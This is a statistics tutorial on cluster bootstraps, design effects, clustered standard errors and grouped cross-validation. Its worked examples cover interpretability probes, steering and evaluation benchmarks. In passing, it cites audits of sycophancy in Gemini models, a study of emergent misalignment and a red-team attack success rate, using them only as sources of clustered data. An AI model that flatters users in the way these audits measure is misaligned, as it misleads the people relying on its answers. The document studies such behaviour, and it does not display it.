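# Cluster bootstrap and cross-fitting for interpretability claims with several observations per item

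## Items, observations and what an interpretability claim estimates

The cluster bootstrap and cross-fitting are statistical methods for data in which several rows come from the same source. The cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a result by resampling whole groups of related rows, whereas the ordinary bootstrap resamples single rows. Cross-fitting trains a classifier on some of the groups, applies it to the groups left out, and repeats this until every group has been scored by a classifier that was not trained on it. Both methods matter in interpretability, the study of what neural networks such as language models compute internally and how this produces their behaviour. Interpretability researchers often start with a few dozen questions and write each one in several wordings or sample several answers to it, producing hundreds of rows. How much evidence those rows provide depends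 on how similar the rows from the same question are and on what the researchers claim.

### Probes, directions and interventions

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from these activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a typical one. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" they took the activation at the final token, subtracted the average over the training set to get $\tilde{h}$, and fitted a weight vector $w$ so that

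$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h}),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The typical claim from a probe is "layer 12 encodes truth". What the probe measures is narrower: a linear rule can separate true from false statements of this kind at layer 12. The qualification matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes that Poulis and colleagues fitted to plain statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, yet at layers 4 to 10 the same probes ranked almost every false negated statement ("The city of Paris is not in France") above the true ones. At layer 12, which an earlier study had picked for its analysis, a direction that flips under negation still explained about as much of the truth-related variance as one that does not.

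A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a property. One example is the probe's weight vector $w$. Another is the difference in means, $v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{true}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{false})$, which takes less computation because it needs no optimisation. The direction in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) comes from fifty labelled examples, and applying it takes one dot product. The typical claim about a direction is "the model represents correctness along this direction".

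Probes only read activations, while interventions change them as the model runs and record the effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines steering as adding a multiple of a direction to the activation, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. An example of a steering claim is "adding this vector makes the model refuse". Ablation removes something, such as the output of one component or the part of the activation along a direction, and the claim is then "without this direction the model stops refusing". Patching uses two inputs that differ in a controlled way. Researchers run the model on the corrupted input but insert one layer's activations from the clean run, and if the clean answer returns, they call that layer causally important (*Negative Before Positive*, 2026). According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Marks and Tegmark used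 patching to locate truth representations in LLaMA-2. Many later studies reuse their true/false datasets.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use two terms from statistics to distinguish such claims. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, and an estimator is the procedure that approximates it from data. A probe's accuracy estimates decodability, which is how well one can predict the property from the activations. Steering, ablation and patching estimate an effect, which is the average change in some output measure when researchers edit the activations. High decodability does not establish an effect. Both are averages over a set of prompts, so a claim about either is incomplete unless it specifies which prompts the average should cover.

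### How observations come to share an item

An item is the underlying unit of a study, such as a question, a fact, an entity or a problem. An observation is one row of data, such as one prompt with its activation and its score. A cluster is a set of observations that share an item or another source and that the analysis keeps together.

Repeated sampling is the most common way to get several observations from one item. In the preprint *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) sampled four solutions to each of 170 school maths problems, which gave 680 answers to probe. Each solution is a trace, meaning one sampled chain of reasoning or sequence of actions produced for an item. A single trace can also supply many rows of data. On a set of logic questions, Kirin read the hidden states over the first 16 tokens of a trace, then over longer stretches of up to 128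 tokens. These readings come from the same question and also overlap.

Rewording an item also produces several observations of it. Researchers insert different items into a template, a fixed wording such as "The city of ___ is in ___". If they then add a negated template, each city contributes a true statement and a false one built from nearly the same words. Translation has the same effect. MGSM, a multilingual maths test, has 2,500 questions, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, counts 250 clusters because each problem appears in several languages. Items also recur when researchers run the same prompts through several models. The 8,830 responses in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, come from 350 prompts.

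Several of these mechanisms often occur together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a cluster as one evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and every text the model generated from any of them. In one set of measurements, 670 generations form 52 clusters. The paper applies three clustering rules to different measurements, so its cluster counts cannot be added to give a single sample size.

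Some data files have no column that names the item. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tests several popular benchmarks for groups of prompts with similar meaning, using the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. Every benchmark scored above 0.6. Near-duplicate prompts add little information beyond the first prompt in their group, whether or not anyone planned them.

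### Fifty questions or four hundred prompts

The following sections use the same example. A researcher takes 50 factual questions and pairs each with one proposed answer, 25 true and 25 false. She inserts each pair into 8 templates, which gives 50 × 8 = 400 prompts, and records the layer-12 activation for each prompt. A probe she fitted earlier on other questions labels each prompt true or false and gets 300 of the 400 right, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Is her sample size 50 or 400?

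She cannot tell from the 75% alone. Suppose the 100 errors are scattered over the questions, about two per question. Then knowing the question hardly helps predict whether the probe gets a prompt right, and she has close to 400 separate tries. Now suppose the probe is right on 37 questions in all eight templates, right on one question in four of them, and wrong on 12 questions in all eight. The accuracy is still 300 out of 400, but once she has seen one prompt for a question, the other seven add almost no information. A new set of 50 questions could easily contain 8 hard ones, or 17, and the accuracy would change accordingly.

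Miller's framework makes this exact. He treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions and splits the score on question $i$ into two parts, $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$. The term $x_i$ is the average score the question would get over endless repetition; $\epsilon_i$, with variance $\sigma_i^2$, is the deviation of one particular try. With $n$ questions and $K$ independent tries at each, the overall average has variance

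$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

In the example, $n$ is 50 and $K$ is 8, so the variation within questions is divided by 400, but the variation between questions is divided by only 50.

Which of these terms belongs in the error bar depends on the claim. A claim about exactly these 400 prompts needs no error bar, because a fixed prompt gives the same activation each time and 300 out of 400 is a count. If the claim is about these 50 questions in other wordings, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and the divisor is 400. Even this is optimistic, because all the questions share the same eight templates and one bad template lowers the results for 50 prompts at once. If the claim is about new questions, Var(x)/50 stays, and adding templates does not reduce it. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited repetition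 removes at most two thirds of the variance.

The claim "Layer 12 encodes truth" covers questions beyond those tested, as most interpretability claims do. Since 1973, linguists and psychologists have used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for treating the particular words or sentences in a study as if they were the whole language. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) shows how this kind of error can affect a study's conclusions. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, had turned 100 maths questions into 50 variants each and reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the models with an analysis that lets each question have its own difficulty and resamples questions instead of single answers. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change.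 GSM-Symbolic tested reasoning rather than activations, but its data have the same layout, with several observations per item.

The choice of unit can also change the quantity being estimated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a published safety result in which 4 of 328 adversarial prompts succeeded, with five responses sampled per prompt. The success rate per prompt is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the publication does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were successes. In one flagged case, the attack worked in only about half of the responses to that prompt.

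### Intervals, the bootstrap and cross-validation

A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that should contain the true value with a stated reliability. For an average over many independent scores, Miller computes a 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the researcher treats the 400 prompts as independent, her standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 400}$, or 2.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 70.8% to 79.2%. If the eight prompts of a question always succeed or fail together, she has only 50 independent scores, so the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval runs from 63.0% to 87.0%.

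The ordinary bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula. The researcher writes her 400 scores, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, on 400 slips of paper. She draws 400 slips with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37% never appear, and computes the accuracy of the draw. She repeats this a few thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of the 95% interval, which are again about 71% and 79%. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, since the formula already gives the interval, and reserves the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for clustering, because drawing individual slips assumes that they are independent.

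Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. Here, each sample is a repeat of the whole study with 50 new questions, and the true value is the probe's accuracy over all such questions. A 95% interval should contain that value in 95% of repeats. If the probe always gets either all or none of a question's prompts right, an interval that treats the 400 prompts as independent contains it in only about 51%. Real data usually lie between this extreme and full independence. In *The Granularity Gap*, the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, a figure based on the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance.

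Cross-validation addresses a different problem, which is that a probe scores too well on the data used to fit it. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, called folds, fits the probe on all but one, scores the fold left out, and repeats this until every row has a score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a standard case, with five folds over 3,000 trivia trials and a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position.

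### Precision, independence and the null

These tools answer separate questions, and papers often offer one answer where readers need another.

The interval describes precision, which is how far the 75% would move with another sample of 50 questions. Resampling whole questions gives a reasonable estimate of this, but it can't show whether 75% was the right number. If something has inflated the score, the bootstrap puts an interval of about the right width around an inflated value.

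Test data related to the training data can inflate scores. Suppose the researcher had no earlier probe and ran five-fold cross-validation on her 400 prompts, dividing them at random. On average, between five and six of each test prompt's seven siblings would be in the training set, and the probe could succeed by recognising the question. Kirin reports that this error raised the results in earlier versions of his own preprint. The remedy is grouped folds, which keep all observations of an item in the same part. Grouped folds make the test questions independent of the training questions, but the eight prompts of one test question still resemble each other, so the interval needs its own correction. Grouped folds also don't prevent inflation from choosing the best result. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) keeps all attempts at a problem in one fold, but it reports the best score across layers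 and chooses that layer by the same scores, with no further data held back.

A precise score from a clean split can still mean little if the same procedure would have produced it without the property of interest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. A simple probe on the model's activations for 300 film-review sentences still predicted whether a review was positive at better than chance under cross-validation.

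The input text alone may also be enough to predict the labels. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on the letter and word sequences of published true/false statements. On two datasets that compare numbers, these classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe on the activations has almost no room to improve on them. A text classifier trained on those two datasets and tested on Spanish–English translations reached only 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. The same kind of probe can therefore be informative in one test but not in another, and its raw score does not distinguish the two cases.

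In the example, 50% is therefore only the most lenient baseline for the probe's 75% accuracy. Shuffled labels, random weights and a text-only classifier each remove something different, and each may give a baseline above 50%. If a classifier that uses only the words of the 400 prompts gets 74% of them right, the probe's accuracy is almost no evidence about layer 12, and writing the questions in eighty templates would not change that.

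## How ignoring shared items narrows confidence intervals

The researcher with 50 questions and 400 prompts measured her probe's accuracy at 75%. Her confidence interval is 70.8% to 79.2% if all the prompts are independent, and 63.0% to 87.0% if prompts from the same question are completely dependent. The right interval usually lies between these two, depending on the intra-cluster correlation ρ, the correlation between the scores of two observations from the same cluster. In her data, ρ measures how strongly success on one wording of a question correlates with success on another.

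### The design effect

Take G clusters of m observations each, so that n = Gm. Suppose every score has variance σ², two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and scores from different clusters are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. Each cluster contributes m variances of σ². Each of its m observations also pairs with m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the mean:

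$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{G\,[\,m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\,]}{(Gm)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Gm}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,].$$

The fraction σ²/(Gm) is the variance of the mean for n independent observations, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. The design effect rises from 1 at ρ = 0, where the effective sample size is n, to m at ρ = 1, where it is G. The formula is Miller's variance formula from the previous section in different notation, with ρ as the share of the total variance that lies between questions.

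Suppose ρ is 0.5 in the example. If the probe gets one prompt right, it has an 87.5% chance of getting another prompt for the same question right, compared with 37.5% if it gets the first one wrong. The design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 89 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 4.5, from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 66% to 84%. A nominal 95% interval that ignored the clustering would contain the true accuracy in only about 64% of repeated studies.

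More templates barely help. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{G}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right].$$

Adding templates shrinks only the second term in the bracket, while adding questions shrinks everything. With ρ = 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%, the researcher's options look like this:

| Questions | Templates | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
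| 50 | 8 | 400 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 16 | 800 | 4.5 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 800 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.2 |

If writing a new question costs no more than adding a template, the researcher should spend her budget on questions. (The table ignores variation between templates, which is a separate source of error and a good reason to use more than one.)

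The effective sample size can never exceed G/ρ, which is 100 in the example. For a single cluster the ceiling is 1/ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the number of correlated judgments from one cluster that match $n_0$ independent ones:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}.$$

At ρ = 0.05, matching 10 independent judgments takes 19 correlated ones and matching 19 takes 361. No number of them matches 20.

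Repeated ratings of the same item by a language model approach this ceiling quickly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Correlations between ratings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, unlimited repetition would be worth only 1.99 independent ratings.

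The effective sample size summarizes a variance, so using it for other purposes requires care. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls using it in an exact binomial calculation a first-order heuristic. A beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from cluster to cluster, is more principled. The choice between the two matters most when successes are rare, as with attacks that almost never work, because a normal approximation is also poor in that case.

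### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires an estimate of ρ and works best when clusters have similar sizes. Miller gives a formula that needs neither. Let $d_{ic}$ be the deviation of observation i in cluster c from the overall mean. The squared standard error is then

$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = SE^2_{\text{naive}} + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i \neq j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}.$$

The naive standard error is the usual one for independent scores. The double sum adds up the cross terms, which are the products of the deviations for every pair of observations in the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders. In the example, two right answers to the same question contribute 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, two wrong ones contribute 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and a right one with a wrong one contributes −0.1875. The standard error therefore rises when answers to the same question agree and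 falls when they disagree. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the cross terms roughly cancel, leaving the standard error near its naive value.

In the lopsided case from the previous section, 37 questions are always answered correctly, 12 are always answered incorrectly and one is split evenly. The cross terms add up to 509. Dividing by 400² gives 0.00318, nearly seven times the naive variance of 0.00047. The clustered standard error is 6.0 points, just under the 6.1 points for complete dependence. The usual estimate of ρ, which compares the variance between questions with the variance within them, is 0.97.

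In the opposite case, the probe gets exactly six of eight prompts right on every question, so the negative cross terms cancel the naive variance completely and the formula returns zero. This would happen if the probe failed on the same two templates every time. An estimate of zero is reasonable for new questions in these eight templates, since every question tested so far gave the same score, but it would be badly wrong for new templates.

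Miller derives the formula from an intercept-only regression, treating the clusters as independent draws. The formula relies on having many clusters, and its estimate tends to be too small when there are only a few.

### How large the correction is in practice

Miller applied the formula to the scores of Anthropic models on standard tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one (1.34 against 0.44 points). For MGSM, the maths test that has each problem in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. RACE-H, another reading test, has 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, and its ratio was only 1.10. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading tests in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

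The ratio depends on both ρ and cluster size, and either can make it large. *The Granularity Gap*, the single-author audit of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in Gemini models, measured a ρ of only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the design effect was 5.15. This reduces 8,830 responses to the effective sample size of 1,716 mentioned earlier. The audit reports that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. The preprint *Who Gets Named* (2026), on when language models name individual people in their answers, has twenty responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.258, which reduces 2,400 responses to an effective 407.

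At the other extreme, the observations for each item are near-copies of one another. *GYROval* (2026) tests the cultural values of language models with 225 short scenarios and runs each one many times at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Using the 6,750 runs as the sample size instead of the 225 scenarios would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) builds many variants of each question from a set of rules for industrial maintenance. Variants of one rule correlate at about 0.90 across 30 models, and accounting for this correlation increases the half-width of the confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5 points at an accuracy of 75%.

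| Data | Observations per cluster | ρ | Design effect | Factor on standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.88 |
| DROP (Miller) | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 | 3.05 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| *GYROval* | 30 | near 1 | about 30 | 5.5 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 45 | 0.90 | about 40 | about 6 |

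The values of ρ for Miller's three tests are calculated from his ratios and the average cluster sizes. They are rough, especially where the number of questions varies widely between passages.

A value of ρ from one study may not apply to another. In *The Granularity Gap*, the responses to each prompt come from eight models under three system prompts, and these conditions changed the scores a great deal. The resulting differences count as variation within a prompt, which lowers ρ. Responses collected under a single condition might well have a higher ρ.

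These figures describe what models write or choose, and measurements on activations may cluster more strongly or more weakly. The interpretability study *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that the problem can be severe for activations too. For one of its measurements, counting rows as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

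### Findings that survive and findings that do not

A wider interval overturns a finding only if the effect was small compared with the corrected standard error. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, asked four language models for research proposals based on 200 small groups of related papers. A judge model compared the proposals in pairs, six per group and 1,200 in all. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which one wins. When they resampled the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 pairs, the intervals for the strengths became 11% to 27% wider. The ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

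The ranking was this stable because neighbouring models' strengths were at least 0.5 apart, while even the corrected intervals were only about 0.3 wide from end to end. The judge's order-dependent verdicts and ties threatened the ranking more than clustering did, and no choice of resampling unit would have revealed this. In 250 of the 1,200 comparisons, the judge either changed its verdict when it read the proposals in the other order or declared a tie at least once. If every one of these went to the lower-ranked model, first and second place would swap, and so would third and fourth.

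*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger test because the correlation within its clusters is high. It contains 10,709 image-generation prompts that look harmless to most people but are offensive in one culture. The prompts are based on 1,452 documented symbols, gestures and practices, with about seven prompts for each. One judge model scored every prompt for harm from 0 to 10 with background knowledge of the relevant region, and a second judge scored it without that knowledge. The informed judge's scores were 0.82 points higher on average.

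Prompts about the same symbol are close to paraphrases, so Jang and colleagues averaged the gaps within each of 1,410 clusters and analysed the cluster means. The average gap became 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.86. It changed slightly because each cluster now has equal weight, however many prompts it contains. The effect sizes in the paper imply that gaps within a cluster correlate at about 0.8 and that the half-width of the interval grew from roughly 0.025 to 0.06. Even after this large correction, the gap is about 25 standard errors from zero.

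The study's general finding holds, but almost half of its more detailed findings lose their support when the analysis accounts for clusters. Jang and colleagues also tested the gap separately in 60 combinations of region and type of harm, correcting for multiple tests. Treating prompts as independent gave 42 significant combinations, and the clustered analysis left 23. For hateful content in East Asia, for example, 251 prompts came from only 34 clusters, and a gap of 0.50 was no longer significant. The remaining 23 fit the pattern the researchers expected, with 21 in the 30 combinations where harm depends most on local meanings and none in the 18 where it depends least.

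Clustering can also show that an effect distinguishable from zero is not clearly large enough to matter. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much the verdicts of judge models change when someone rewords the instructions. Several of the judges came from the same vendor, and treating them as independent overstated precision by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. With judges clustered by vendor, the effect of rewording was still distinguishable from zero on all four tasks, but on two of them it no longer clearly exceeded the study's declared smallest effect size of interest.

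Confidence intervals that are too narrow are most likely to mislead when the scores being compared are close. *DiagnosticIQ* compared the four closest pairs among the top models rule by rule and found no significant differences. Interpretability papers that rank layers or probes by a point or two of accuracy face a similar risk.

### Why a comparison within items can be more precise

A high ρ widens the interval around a mean, but it can narrow the interval around a difference. Suppose a researcher measures the same items under two conditions, such as with and without a steering vector. The score without steering is $a_i + e_i$, where $a_i$ is the item's own level and $e_i$ is noise. With steering it is $a_i + \delta + e_i'$, where δ is the effect. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels $a_i$ and leaves $\delta + e_i' - e_i$, so differences in level between items don't widen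 the interval.

Here is a small invented case, with the probability that a model answers "true" to four questions:

| Question | Without steering | With steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.08 |
| Standard error | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Treating the two columns as separate samples gives the difference a standard error of $\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.17^2}$, or 0.24, so an effect of −0.08 would be indistinguishable from zero. The standard error of the four paired differences is 0.03. Four questions are too few to build an interval on, but the variation shared by the two columns also cancels with four hundred.

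Miller writes the gain as a subtraction. If n questions have average scores $x_A$ and $x_B$ under the two conditions, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by $2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)/n$. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and no noise, the variance falls by a fraction equal to their correlation. (Miller's own illustration, with a correlation of 0.5, states a reduction of one third. The variances of 1/12 and covariance of 1/24 that he gives make it one half.)

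The running example shows how much depends on the layout. Suppose four of the eight templates use formal wording and four use casual wording, and the researcher wants to know whether the probe does better on one kind. She compares 200 prompts with 200 others. She also compares the probe's accuracy on the 25 questions with true answers and the 25 with false ones, again 200 prompts against 200. If she treats all prompts as independent, both differences get a standard error of 4.3 points. With ρ = 0.5 for every pair of prompts from the same question, neither figure is right:

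- For formal against casual wording, every question appears on both sides and its difficulty cancels. The variance shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ, and the standard error is 3.1 points.
- For true against false, every question appears on one side only and nothing cancels. The full design effect of 4.5 applies, and the standard error is 9.2 points.

Multiplying every standard error in a paper by the same factor is therefore a mistake. In *Who Gets Named*, all the models answered the same prompts, which makes comparisons between models more precise. The paper notes that applying the design effect to these comparisons would widen their confidence intervals when they should be narrower. It does apply the design effect to comparisons between different sets of prompts, but estimates it within each set, because pooling the sets would count the difference between them as variation between prompts. In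 one comparison of query languages, the estimated design effect was 5.35 with the sets pooled and 3.83 within sets.

For the same reason, the factor of 2.3 in *The Granularity Gap* applies only to the average over all 8,830 responses. The audit's main claims compare three generations of Gemini models on the same 350 prompts, and the difference between generations is still highly significant in a test that ranks them within each prompt ($p \approx 10^{-53}$).

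Pairing removes differences in items' general level, but not in how strongly items respond. If a steering vector works well on some questions and barely on others, the eight differences for one question will resemble each other, and 400 differences again come from only 50 clusters. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeats each paired comparison several times per programming task, therefore calculates ρ and the design effect from the paired differences. Miller's clustered formula can also be applied to differences instead of scores. In CuRSE-Bench, both judges score the same prompt, so every gap is already a paired difference, yet the gaps within a cluster still correlate at about 0.8.

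## Resampling whole items step by step

Miller's clustered formula gives the standard error of a mean or of a difference between means. Many interpretability results are other statistics, such as a ranking measure, a ratio of two rates or a coefficient from a fitted model. The cluster bootstrap works for most of these because it only requires recomputing the statistic. It approximates repeating the study with new items by drawing from the items already collected.

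### The algorithm, and one draw by hand

For a dataset with G items, the steps are:

1. Draw G items with replacement.
2. Keep every observation of each drawn item. An item drawn twice contributes all its observations twice.
3. Give each draw its own cluster identifier, so that two copies of an item count as two clusters.
4. Recompute the whole statistic on the new dataset, including any weighting or model fitting behind the original result.
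5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a few thousand times and store the results.
6. Form an interval from the stored results, for example from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile.

Suppose the researcher had only four questions with two prompts each. The probe outputs a probability that each prompt is true, and she counts the prediction as right if that probability is on the correct side of 0.5.

| Question | Correct label | Probe's probability of "true" | Right (1) or wrong (0) |
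|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.90, 0.80 | 1, 1 |
| B | true | 0.70, 0.40 | 1, 0 |
| C | false | 0.60, 0.55 | 0, 0 |
| D | false | 0.20, 0.10 | 1, 1 |

The accuracy is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Her first draw is B, D, D, A. The new dataset has scores of 1 and 0 for B, 1 and 1 for each copy of D, and 1 and 1 for A, so the accuracy is 7 out of 8. Question C was not drawn, so both of its errors are missing. If the next draw is C, C, B, A, the accuracy falls to 3 out of 8.

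Four questions give only 4⁴ = 256 equally likely draws, so she can list them all instead of sampling. The standard deviation of their accuracies is 20.7 points, which is the bootstrap standard error. Drawing the eight prompts individually would have given a standard error of 17.1 points.

The identifiers in step 3 matter when the statistic comes with its own standard error or includes a term for each item, though they don't change the accuracy itself. In the draw B, D, D, A, for example, the clustered standard error is 10.8 points if the two copies of D have separate identifiers and 11.7 if they share one.

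Weighting observations can replace copying rows. *MisleadQA* (2026), which measures how misleading context affects language models, counts how often each of its 489 source clusters appears in a draw and weights the cluster's observations by that count. For averages and rates, this gives the same result as copying.

More bootstrap draws reduce the simulation noise, but not the uncertainty that comes from having only four questions, or fifty. With 1,000 draws, about 25 results should lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, give or take 5. With 10,000 draws, about 250 should, give or take 16. That is a smaller relative error, so the ends of the interval vary less from run to run.

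### Percentile and studentized intervals

The percentile interval in step 6 is simple and never extends beyond 100%, but it works badly for proportions close to 0 or 1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, a single-author preprint, simulated this for recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. With a true recall of 0.95 and 20 independent texts, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value in only 66% of samples. This happens because a classifier with a recall of 0.95 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no errors on 20 texts. Every draw from such a sample is also perfect, so the interval is the single point 1.

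To stop the interval from collapsing, Anglin adds one made-up success and one made-up failure to the data before resampling. For clustered data, both belong to a single made-up person. This also pulls the interval slightly towards 0.5.

A studentized interval measures each draw's deviation in units of that draw's own standard error. If $\hat\theta$ is the original estimate and $\hat\theta^*$ the estimate in one draw, the researcher computes

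$$t^* = \frac{\hat\theta^* - \hat\theta}{SE^*}$$

for every draw, finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the $t^*$ values, and forms the interval

$$\left[\;\hat\theta - t^*_{0.975}\,SE,\;\; \hat\theta - t^*_{0.025}\,SE\;\right].$$

The percentiles swap places because a draw whose estimate is above the sample's estimate corresponds to a sample whose estimate is above the true value, so the correction must be downward. The advantage of this method is that the interval widens when the standard error is itself uncertain, as it is with few items, because the $t^*$ values are then more spread out.

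But the method needs a usable standard error in every draw. In the example with four questions, 16 of the 256 draws contain only A and D, one contains only B and one contains only C. All the clusters in each of these 18 draws have the same accuracy, so the standard error is zero and $t^*$ is infinite. Because $t^*$ is positive infinity in more than 2.5% of draws, the studentized interval has no lower limit. With fifty questions of mixed difficulty, such draws are too rare to matter, but they become a problem again in larger studies when the outcome is rare.

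### Unequal clusters and statistics that are not means

Suppose question D had ten prompts instead of two, all answered correctly. The accuracy over prompts would be 13 out of 16, or 81%, while the average of the four questions' accuracies would still be 62.5%. Both are legitimate, but the average over questions estimates how the probe does on a typical new question, while the average over prompts estimates how it does on a typical new prompt. The average over prompts is of interest only if the mix of prompts in the study resembles the mix she cares about.

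Whichever average she reports, she has to compute the same one in every draw. The draws will differ in size, here from 8 to 40 rows. She should leave them that way, because trimming them to 16 rows would break up clusters.

The choice of weighting can change an estimate by far more than its standard error. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task and estimated how many options a model effectively chooses among at each token. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems, the estimate was 3.57 when every token counted equally and 5.31 when every answer did. The first is lower because this model's longer answers, which contribute more of the tokens, were more predictable per token. Resampling the prompts 2,000 times, with all 100 answers to a prompt kept together, gave standard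 errors of only 0.04 and 0.12.

Probes are often scored by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a true and a false prompt. The probe ranks 14 of them correctly and misranks the two that pair B's 0.40 with a prompt of C, so the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875.

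A single question has no AUC here because all its prompts have the same label. The researcher therefore cannot average AUCs across questions and has to pool the rows of each draw and rank them again. The draw B, D, D, A gives an AUC of 1, and C, C, B, A gives 0.75. Researchers recalculate other statistics in each draw too. Wang and colleagues, for instance, refitted their whole Bradley–Terry ranking every time. If a claim also covers the training of the probe, step 4 includes refitting the probe, which needs its own precautions.

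The AUC is undefined for some draws, such as A, A, A, B, which contains no false statement. With two true and two false questions, one draw in eight is all true or all false. With 25 of each, such draws almost never happen. The researcher could also draw 25 true and 25 false questions separately, which would match her design, since she fixed those numbers in advance.

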